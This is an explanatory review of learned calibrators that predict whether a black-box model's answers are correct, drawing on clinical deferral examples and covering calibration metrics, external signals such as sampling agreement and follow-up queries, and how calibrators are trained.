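# Learned calibrators that predict a model's reliability from external signals

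## What a learned calibrator is and how it is judged

A learned calibrator is a secondary model that estimates how likely a given output of another model, the primary model, is to be correct. It is fitted to a record of the primary model's past successes and failures. Much of the interest in calibrators comes from people who rely on a model they cannot inspect. For example, a clinic that buys software to detect bleeding on head scans receives little more than an answer for each scan, because the vendor keeps the network and its training data private. Le, Paschali and colleagues point out in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (2026) that users of commercial radiology AI see only probability scores, or sometimes only a yes or no. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Fang, Johnston and colleagues describe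 as black boxes all the radiology models that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared and hospitals have deployed.

Suppose the clinic knows from an audit that the software is right on 80% of scans. A radiologist can't use that figure to decide which outputs to recheck, because it is the same for every patient. A calibrator estimates the probability that each output is correct. The clinic can then act on the high-scoring outputs and send the rest to a clinician, which is called deferral.

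In symbols, let $x$ be the question put to the primary model (a scan, a patient record, a written query), $a$ its answer and $s$ any other signals available about that answer. Let $z$ equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calibrator is a function

$$g(x, a, s) \approx P(z = 1 \mid x, a, s).$$

For past cases, the value of $z$ is the correctness label, which comes from a reference answer, an expert or a grading model. The calibrator estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct, not the probability that the patient has the condition. If a diagnostic model gives a 10% chance of bleeding and reports "no bleed", it implies a 90% chance that its answer is right. A calibrator might estimate 70% instead, because the model has often missed bleeds on similar scans.

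### Levels of access

What can go into $s$ depends on how much the vendor exposes. With text-only access, the user sees just the written answer, or the label if the primary model is a classifier. The user can get more information by repeating the question, rewording it or putting it to another model.

The next level up is token probabilities, the probabilities that a language model assigned to each word or word fragment as it produced the answer. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that some commercial interfaces, including OpenAI's, return these probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, while others return none. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) find in *Pinocchio* that token probabilities are increasingly unavailable for recent models.

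A deeper level of access includes hidden states, the numerical activations inside the network. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes a classifier that takes the question, the answer and the activations and predicts whether the answer is right. The calibrator in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) also takes hidden states as input, so it works only on models whose internals are open. Full access includes the weights. Someone with the weights can run the network many times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). If they can also retrain the network, they can build several copies and compare their predictions (deep ensembles).

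An external signal is anything observable without the primary model's weights, activations or training data. Hidden states and full logits, the raw scores behind every token probability, are internal signals. Most papers use the terms "black-box" and "white-box" instead, but they draw the line in different places. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reserves "black-box" for methods that need only generated text. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey by Ou, Liang and colleagues, classes semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary, as white-box. Wang and Zhang's *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as black-box. Both labels are defensible, because semantic entropy can be computed either by weighting the sampled answers by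 their token probabilities or by counting them. Comparing "black-box" results across papers therefore requires knowing which version the researchers ran.

### Calibration and discrimination

Write $p_i$ for the score that a calibrator gives to answer $i$, and $z_i$ for whether that answer was right. The scores are calibrated if

$$P(z = 1 \mid p = q) = q \quad \text{for every score } q,$$

so that of the answers scored 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual summary of departures from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). In the population it is the average of $|P(z=1 \mid p) - p|$. To estimate it from $N$ labelled answers, researchers sort the scores into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and compute

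$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf is the mean score there.

The binned ECE estimate can be too low or too high. It is too low when opposite errors cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns. Suppose a bin holds 100 answers scored 0.82, of which 92 are right, and 100 scored 0.88, of which 78 are right. The mean score and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though every score is off by 0.10. Sampling noise can make the estimate too high, and *V-ECE* (2026) notes that it is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 20 answers in a bin and a true accuracy of 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07 between the mean score and the observed accuracy. A sound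 calibrator can therefore look faulty on a small clinical test set.

Discrimination is the other property, and it concerns only the order of the scores: how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With $N_1$ right answers and $N_0$ wrong ones,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_1 N_0} \sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,z_j=0} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j] \Bigr).$$

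The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some versions of the formula, including the one in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* by Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), leave out the term for ties. This matters when a model gives hundreds of answers the same score, as language models do when they state their confidence in round numbers.

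AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. They add that no AUROC value is enough to call a model useful.

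The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - z_i)^2.$$

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) splits the Brier score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is how far the accuracies at different scores spread around the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty equals $\bar z(1-\bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the primary model's overall accuracy. Because this term depends on the primary model, Brier scores are hard to compare between primary models. A constant score equal to the overall accuracy gets a Brier score of 0.16 when the model is right 80% of the time and 0.0475 when it is right 95% of the time, though it has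 no skill in either case.

### Coverage and selective risk

A clinic that defers cases needs to know how many outputs it can accept and how many of those will be wrong. For a threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of outputs that score at least $\tau$, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[p_i \ge \tau], \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i \ge \tau]\,(1 - z_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i \ge \tau]}.$$

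*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models reading brain scans, uses these definitions. They lead to a single practical figure, the largest coverage that any threshold allows while the selective risk stays within a chosen limit.

Suppose a primary model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. Calibrator A gives every answer a score of 0.8. Calibrator B gives 0.95 to 700 answers, of which 665 (95%) are right, and 0.45 to the other 300, of which 135 (45%) are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, because each score matches the share of answers that are right. A third calibrator separates the same two groups as B but is overconfident, with scores of 0.99 and 0.85.

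| Calibrator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Coverage at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.8 for all | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0% |
| B: 0.95 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.83 | 70% |
| Overconfident B: 0.99 and 0.85 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.83 | 70% |

Calibrator A gives every answer the same score, the 80% accuracy found in the audit, so the clinic can only accept all the answers, with 20% errors, or none. Its resolution is zero, and its Brier score consists only of the uncertainty term, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. B has a resolution of 0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.0525, which lowers its Brier score to 0.1075. Of the 160,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, B scores the right answer higher in 68.6% and ties in 28.5%. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUROC of 0.83. With B, the clinic can accept 700 answers, 35 of which are wrong.

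The overconfident version keeps the ranking and therefore the 70%. But a clinic that treated its scores as accurate probabilities and accepted every answer above 0.8 would also accept the lower group, in which 165 of 300 answers are wrong. Discrimination determines how much the clinic could safely accept, but the clinic needs calibration to read the right threshold off the scores.

B's 0.95 is calibrated, but it is still an average. Suppose 500 of the 700 high-scoring answers concern scans from one machine, with 490 right, and the other 200 concern scans from another, with 175 right. The total right is still 665 and the ECE is still zero, but the error rate is 2% on the first machine and 12.5% on the second. Van Calster and colleagues call a model strongly calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies for every combination of inputs. They regard that standard as unachievable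 in practice and suggest separate calibration plots for important subgroups instead.

### Recalibration, stated confidence and untrained judges

Three other methods produce a number that looks like a probability of being right. The simplest is recalibration, which fits a map from an existing score to observed accuracy. Platt scaling uses a logistic curve, $\sigma(\alpha c + \beta)$, where $c$ is the existing score and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) treats both as confidence estimators with a single input, the raw confidence. A learned calibrator in the fuller sense uses the question, the answer and other signals, so it can give different probabilities to two answers with the same raw score.

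That difference decides what each can repair. Recalibration would turn the overconfident B into B, by mapping 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.85 to 0.45, but it could do nothing for A. Any strictly increasing map leaves the order of the scores unchanged, and with it the AUROC and the coverage available at a given error rate. Hayes and colleagues recorded the effect on the confidence that language models stated in their own answers: Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.299 to 0.034 and left the AUROC at 0.610. (Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores into ties, and it moved the AUROC slightly, to 0.644.)

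Stated confidence is the figure a language model gives with its answer when a user asks for one. It takes little extra computation and needs no labelled data. Wang and Zhang caution that it may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested it on 3,888 brain MRI slices with eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images. On slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no threshold on any model's stated confidence selected even a small set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less, even though the researchers used the known outcomes to search for one. When the allowed error rate was 10%, Gemma-4-12B kept 24.4% of slices and the other models kept at most 2.5%. Gemma-4-12B's confidence scores suggest a reason. Pooled over patients and healthy volunteers, they averaged 0.969 when it correctly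 reported a tumour and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one, so recalibration cannot separate the two groups.

An untrained judge is a second model that a user asks whether the primary model's answer is right. It relies on its own knowledge and has no record of where the primary model tends to fail. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "correctness model" for any system, trained or not, that estimates the probability that an answer is right, and compares several on a broad multiple-choice exam. For answers by the language model Llama-3.1-8B, asking an untrained model for a yes or no and taking the probability of "yes" gave an AUROC of 0.807 and an ECE of 0.219. A calibrator trained on roughly 10,000 of Llama's graded answers reached 0.857 and 0.017. The untrained model already ranked answers well, and training on the graded answers mainly corrected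 the size of the scores. On the harder mixture of tests that Hayes and colleagues assembled, an untrained judge had an AUROC of only 0.532, barely above chance.

### From Platt scaling to models behind an interface

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 to check weather forecasts. In 1999 John Platt fitted a logistic curve to turn a classifier's raw scores into probabilities, and Zadrozny and Elkan applied isotonic regression to the same task in 2002. Language researchers later built calibrators that used more inputs than these scores. Dong and colleagues trained one in 2018 for software that translates sentences into formal queries, and Rodriguez and colleagues used a similar approach in 2019 to decide when a quiz-playing system should answer. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a calibrator for questions unlike those the primary model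 had learned from. Its inputs included the primary model's output probabilities, which many vendors stopped supplying once language models moved behind commercial interfaces. Later calibrators don't need these probabilities. APRICOT, which Ulmer presents in the thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), uses only the text of the question and answer, and Pinocchio extends that approach to many primary models at once.

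## Signals that can be read from outside a model

A user without access to a model's internals can still gather evidence about the reliability of each answer. Some of that evidence comes with the answer. The rest requires more calls to the primary model or a call to a different model, and the cost adds up for a clinic that wants a score for every output.

| Signal | What the user collects | Typical extra calls per answer |
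|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A percentage from the model itself | 0 or 1 |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same question | 5 to 10 |
| Stability under perturbation | Answers to altered versions of the question | About 25 |
| Follow-up questions | Probability of "yes" to questions about the answer | About 50, or hundreds without token probabilities |
| Text of the answer | Length, wording, visible reasoning | 0 |
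| Agreement with another model | A second model's answer or confidence | 1, to the second model |

### Stated confidence

A model can be made to state its confidence by adding one line to the prompt, but in 2026 the stated figures still tend to be too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits models from six AI companies. When OpenAI's model stated at least 90% confidence, its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of those answers were right. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the relevant evidence.

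A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well calibrated its stated confidence is. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than a human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated random baseline. Models that reason step by step before answering seem to do better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five such models, compared with 0.48 for other models.

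Stated confidences are also coarse. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) found in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* that GPT-4 used only eight distinct values across twelve sets of questions and stated 0.9 half the time. Sometimes the confidence is missing. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its answers on one sentiment test after a light rewording of the prompt.

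Even when a model's stated confidence ranks answers well, it may add little information to another signal. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), Gemini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 on medical exam questions, but adding it to a score computed from the model's reasoning raised that score's AUROC by only 0.002. For Claude on a general exam, the gain was 0.112.

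### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Sampling methods assume that a model's correct answers recur while its guesses scatter. The simplest measure is self-consistency, the share of samples that agree. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, placing two answers together if each implies the other. If a share $p_c$ of the samples falls in group $c$, the entropy is

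$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Ten samples that all agree have an entropy of 0, a 5–5 split has 0.69, and a 7–2–1 split has 0.80. By this measure the 7–2–1 split is less certain than the 5–5 split. Self-consistency would rank them the other way, because 70% of the samples agree in the 7–2–1 split and only 50% in the 5–5 split. A calibrator can take both the entropy and the agreement rate as inputs.

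In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared several such scores for ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions from eleven specialties. They sampled ten responses per question and grouped them by the option chosen. Semantic entropy was the strongest method overall, ahead of stated confidence and scores based on token probabilities, but its quality varied by specialty and question type. Good ranking did not imply good calibration, since the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC and some of the worst calibration.

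Hayes and colleagues estimate that sampling methods take five to ten times the computation of a single answer. They also found that these methods stayed near chance on hard reasoning questions, regardless of the number of samples.

### Answers to altered questions

Resampling shows how much an answer depends on chance. Altering the question shows how much it depends on details that shouldn't matter. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, combined both ideas in a small trained calibrator. They used six procedures, which they call perturbations, although two of them leave the question alone:

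- Resampling: ask the same question five times, with different settings for how the model picks its words.
- Paraphrase: translate the text into French and back.
- Reordering: move sentences that contain names to random positions.
- Repetition: include one sentence that contains a name two more times.
- Word removal: delete common words such as "the" and "are", but keep negations.
- Splitting: cut the model's own answer in two at random, and have another model estimate whether the parts contradict each other.

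In one example, a model reads a passage about the Normans and is asked which country Normandy is in. It answers "Iceland" after the paraphrase, "Denmark" after the reordering and "Norway" after the word removal. A reliable answer would have stayed "France".

Each of the first five procedures produces five answers, from which the researchers compute two features. One is the number of distinct meanings. The other is the average word overlap between pairs of answers, which they measure with a standard score called ROUGE. Splitting adds one more feature, the highest probability of contradiction over several cuts, but it only works on answers of several sentences. A logistic regression then turns the features $f_j$ into a probability,

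$$P(z=1) = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_j w_j f_j\Bigr),$$

with weights $w_j$ and intercept $b$ fitted to 1,000 labelled cases. An answer counted as right if its ROUGE overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. That rule is cheap but crude, since a wrong answer can share words with the right one.

On four question-answering datasets and four language models, the calibrator's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 and its ECE from 0.01 to 0.06. It beat the best competing score in all sixteen combinations. The margin reached 0.14 for Llama-2-13B on conversational questions and for Mistral-7B on reading comprehension, but was only 0.02 to 0.05 for GPT-4, the strongest model. The results were worse on summaries, and for those written by BART the AUROC was 0.57, slightly below that of plain word overlap between samples.

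When Pedapati and colleagues gave the competing methods the same number of calls, those methods' AUROCs changed by at most 0.01, so the extra calls do not explain the gains. The labels may explain part of the gains, because the regression used them to learn how to weight several numbers, while each competing score was a single number. The full method takes about 25 calls per question, but cutting the answers per procedure from five to three lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03.

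The researchers also applied each calibrator to language models it had not been built for. One fitted to Llama's answers to trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.94 on GPT-4's answers, against 0.96 for GPT-4's own calibrator. Across the four question-answering datasets, using another model's calibrator lowered AUROC by at most 0.08. The calibrators may have transferred well because, judging by their weights, much the same features mattered for every model on a given dataset. On the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, for example, word overlap after reordering was the most important feature for all four models. But Pedapati and colleagues tested each calibrator only on the dataset that had supplied its training cases, and they expected transfer between datasets to be harder. They also measured only how well the transferred calibrators' scores ranked answers, not whether the probabilities stayed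 calibrated.

### Answers to follow-up questions

A user can also question the model about the answer it has just given. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, built a calibrator called QueRE on this idea. After the primary model answers $a$ to a question $x$, QueRE puts about 50 yes/no questions $q_j$ to it, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?" The researchers wrote nine of these and had GPT-4 generate 40 more. Each feature is the probability that the model's reply is "yes",

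$$f_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j).$$

The inputs also include the model's confidence before and after seeing its answer and, for questions with fixed options, the probability of each option. As before, a logistic regression maps these numbers to the probability that the answer is right.

The predictor needs the probability of "yes" to differ between right and wrong answers, but the replies don't have to be truthful or even relevant. The list includes the question "Are you capable of generating poetry?" When Sam and colleagues replaced the questions with unrelated sentences about forests and markets, the resulting features still carried some information, though usually less.

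For Llama 3 models of three sizes, the researchers compared QueRE with a linear predictor that used the model's last-token hidden state. Each cell gives QueRE's AUROC first and the hidden-state predictor's second.

| Test | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 0.96 / 0.66 | 0.95 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.71 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.96 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.71 |
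| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.80 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.98 | 0.79 / 1.00 |

QueRE won all six comparisons on open-ended questions by wide margins. It won six of fifteen on questions with fixed options and lost badly on hate speech. Some of its lead may come from its small size. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and the researchers fitted each predictor to at most 5,000 examples, so the hidden-state predictor was more likely to overfit. Tests on new data are consistent with this. For Llama-3-70B, a QueRE predictor trained on SQuAD reached 0.90 on Natural Questions, and one trained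 on Natural Questions reached 0.79 on SQuAD. The hidden-state predictor fell to chance in both tests.

The results are weaker on closed models, which matter more to an outside user. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini on the two open-ended tests, QueRE's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71, and a method based on repeated samples beat it in three of the four cases. QueRE did better on mathematics and programming problems, where it scored between 0.68 and 0.79 and beat every alternative. The same features can also identify the model behind an interface. A linear classifier used them to separate GPT-4o-mini from three other models with an AUROC of 0.998. A clinic could use such a check to detect that a vendor had swapped the model.

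QueRE works best with token probabilities. If the interface hides them, the user can put each follow-up question to the model $k$ times and use the share of "yes" replies instead. With ten replies and a true probability of 0.7, that share is typically off by about 0.14. Sam and colleagues prove that the fitted weights still approach the best ones if $k$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled cases. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{n}/k$. In their experiment, the substitution lowered AUROC by less than 0.02. But they ran it with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, where QueRE scored only 0.59 with the real probabilities, which left little room for a larger drop. The method also needs many replies, since asking each of 50 questions ten times takes 500 short replies for every answer scored.

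### The text of the answer

A model's answer can be analysed without querying the model again. Testoni and Calixto noticed that reasoning models often interrupt themselves with questions or the word "Wait". For two open models, they counted both kinds of interruption, measured the length of the reasoning, and fitted a linear regression on these three features to 40% of their clinical questions. On the other 60%, the regression came close to semantic entropy in both discrimination and calibration, using one response per question instead of ten. The method works only if the vendor shows the model's reasoning.

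Cruder features predict reliability less well. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.566 in a comparison by Hayes and colleagues. Their trained calibrator reads up to 800 characters of the answer, and it barely changed its ranking when they removed hedges such as "maybe".

### Agreement with another model

A second model can help predict whether a model's answer is correct, even without access to that answer. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available, so Shrivastava and colleagues paired each GPT-4 answer with the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own answer to the same question. They ranked GPT-4's answers by confidence and measured the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. A random ranking would score 73.5%, GPT-4's overall accuracy. GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5% and Llama 2's probability scored 82.1%. A weighted average of the two scored 83.4%, or 84.6% with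 repeated samples of GPT-4's confidence.

Llama's probability helps predict whether GPT-4 is right because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. It doesn't depend on GPT-4's particular answer, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question would get the same score. It ranked GPT-4's answers hardly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.657 against 0.650. When the two were averaged, Llama's probability mainly helped by breaking ties. Giving it a weight of 0.1% produced 86% of the gain in average accuracy, because it separated the many answers for which GPT-4 had stated a confidence of 0.9.

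Cases that are easy for one model may be hard for a model of a very different kind. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, used the language model Qwen 2.5 7B to predict acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 300 patients. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on 8,000 other admissions. Where XGBoost was most confident, it was right 99% of the time and Qwen only 64.8%. Where XGBoost was moderately confident, both were right on about 73% of patients. XGBoost's confidence would therefore have been misleading if used directly as a score for Qwen.

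Qwen's stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether its predictions were correct. With the patient data alone, its accuracy was 49% and its mean confidence was 0.856. With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose to 68.3% and mean confidence to 0.937. Adding XGBoost's five most important features for each patient raised accuracy to 75.3%, but mean confidence barely changed, at 0.939. For the prompt with worked examples but no XGBoost features, stated confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.533, close to the chance level of 0.5.

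Dasula and colleagues then built a calibrator from the disagreement between the two models. They had Qwen list the five features that mattered most to its prediction, and compared that list with XGBoost's. The calibrator's inputs were

- a disagreement score, $1-\tau$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, so that 0 means identical rankings and 2 means opposite ones;
- how many features the lists shared, whether the top feature matched, and whether the models agreed on which features raised the risk;
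- both models' confidence and the gap between them.

For the prompt with worked examples, a logistic regression on these inputs cut the ECE from 0.254 to 0.043, but its AUROC was only 0.551. It had learned little more than Qwen's average accuracy. A second version, which used XGBoost followed by Platt scaling, had a higher ECE of 0.080 but was better at distinguishing the patients Qwen got right from those it got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.710.

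This small study covers one language model and one task, and the features Qwen listed to explain its prediction may not be the ones it used. XGBoost, the second model, was also the better predictor, with 82.3% accuracy. Qwen was right and XGBoost wrong for only nine of the 300 patients, and choosing between the two by confidence did not improve on XGBoost alone. Disagreement is more useful when the second model is not good enough to replace the first, or when a hospital must keep using the first. Fang and colleagues work on the case where the first model must stay in use, monitoring a brain-scan model by its agreement with an ensemble of other networks.

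### Errors that repeat every time

Sampling methods treat agreement as a sign of correctness, so they fail when a model is consistently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer for which 15 further samples all have the same meaning. The paper tested four language models on science and trivia questions. Semantic entropy separated correct answers from errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the range for self-consistent errors was 0.36 to 0.54. More samples cannot fix this, because these errors already have zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so a correct answer can at best tie with them.

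Larger models do not solve the problem either. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

A different model can catch many self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B's answers through Llama-3.1-70B and trained a classifier on Llama's hidden states. The classifier detected Qwen's self-consistent errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for one trained on Qwen's own hidden states. However, when both models repeat the same wrong answer, neither resampling nor comparing their answers will reveal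 the error.

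## How the secondary model is trained

A calibrator turns signals such as agreement among samples into a probability that the primary model's output is right. To train one, a developer collects the primary model's outputs, labels each one right or wrong, chooses the calibrator's inputs and target, and fits it. If its scores are still inaccurate, the developer corrects them.

### Collecting answers, labels and inputs

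The developer first asks the primary model a set of questions and stores each question with its answer. Hayes and colleagues keep refusals and empty replies and count them as wrong. They also keep all answers to the same question together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the calibrator could learn in training that a particular question is hard, and its test results would overstate how well it does on new questions.

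Each answer then needs a correctness label. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer word for word or passed the ROUGE threshold that Pedapati and colleagues also used. Hayes and colleagues matched answers to a reference on 15 of their 20 test sets and had GPT-5-mini grade answers on the other five against a rubric. The calibrator learns to predict these labels, so it also learns any systematic mistakes in the grading.

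The inputs can be the raw text or a short list of numbers. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, use numbers. They start from existing scores, such as stated confidence or semantic entropy, and add the primary model's record on similar questions. To do this, they set aside part of the labelled data as a reference set. An embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that similar texts lie close together, finds the $k$ reference questions nearest to the new one. The calibrator receives

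- whether the primary model got each of those $k$ questions right, with the mean and standard deviation;
- how similar each of them is to the new question, again with the mean and standard deviation;
- the $c$ existing scores.

That makes $c + 2k + 4$ inputs, or 26 for two scores and ten neighbours. The reference questions have to be separate from the training questions, because otherwise a training question would be its own nearest neighbour and its label would leak into the inputs. Simple classifiers fitted to these inputs consistently beat the original scores. Adding the question's full embedding did not reliably help, and Mbacke and colleagues suspect that so many dimensions would need more training data.

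### Why the loss pulls scores towards the true probability

The most direct target is the correctness label $z_i$ itself. The developer fits the calibrator by adjusting its parameters to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ training answers,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[z_i \ln p_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr],$$

where $p_i$ is again the score for answer $i$. A right answer costs $-\ln p_i$ and a wrong one costs $-\ln(1-p_i)$. A wrong answer with a score of 0.8 therefore costs 1.6, and one with a score of 0.99 costs 4.6.

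The labels are all zeros and ones, yet the loss rewards scores in between. Take a group of answers that look identical to the calibrator, of which a share $q$ are right. If it gives them all the score $p$, the average loss and its slope are

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $p = q$. When 80% of the answers are right, the average loss is 0.50 at a score of 0.8, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.93 at 0.99. A loss that is lowest at the true probability is called a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another example. The average absolute error $|z-p|$ is not a proper scoring rule. For the same group of answers it equals $0.8 - 0.6p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$, so a calibrator fitted to it would give them all a score of 1.

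The best score the secondary model can assign is the share of the primary model's answers that are correct among cases with the same inputs. If the inputs are uninformative, this share equals the primary model's overall accuracy.

This guarantee assumes that the calibrator can represent the best scores, and a simple one often can't. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with one input that ranges from −3 to 3. The label is always 0 when the input is below −1, always 1 when it is above 1, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in between. A logistic curve has to rise smoothly through the middle, so at an input of 0.9 the best-fitting curve gives a score of about 0.79, although only half of the labels there are 1.

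Błasiok and colleagues also prove that scores are perfectly calibrated exactly when no map from old scores to new ones would lower a proper loss. Recalibration works because such a map exists whenever the scores are miscalibrated. Platt scaling and isotonic regression search for it among simple curves. The developer should fit the map on held-out data because the goal is to lower the loss on new answers. A large network trained on a small dataset can keep lowering its training loss by memorising labels, which makes its scores on new answers too extreme.

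Developers can also undo the guarantee themselves. If errors are rare, it is tempting to count each one several times. When each error counts $w$ times, the loss is lowest at

$$p^* = \frac{q}{q + w(1-q)}$$

instead of at $q$. For a primary model that is right 85% of the time, giving right and wrong answers equal total weight means setting $w = 0.85/0.15 \approx 5.7$. An answer with an 85% chance of being right then gets a score of 0.5.

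van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the damage in a clinical model. They used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant, and balanced the training data in three ways: by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or creating synthetic ones. The AUROC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. But balancing inflated the predicted odds of cancer by a factor of about four, enough to turn a 20% risk into roughly 50%. For a calibrator, the same correction would make correct answers look much less reliable than they are.

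### APRICOT and the accuracy of similar questions

An individual label is a noisy guide to a probability. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, one attempt yields only a 0 or a 1. APRICOT, the calibrator that Ulmer and colleagues built, replaces that label with the model's average accuracy on a cluster of similar questions. It has four steps:

1. Put about 12,000 training questions to the primary model and grade the answers.
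2. Embed the questions and group them with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
3. Give every question in a cluster the same target, the share of the cluster's questions that the model got right.
4. Fine-tune DeBERTaV3, a small language model, to predict that target from the text of the question and answer, by minimising the squared error.

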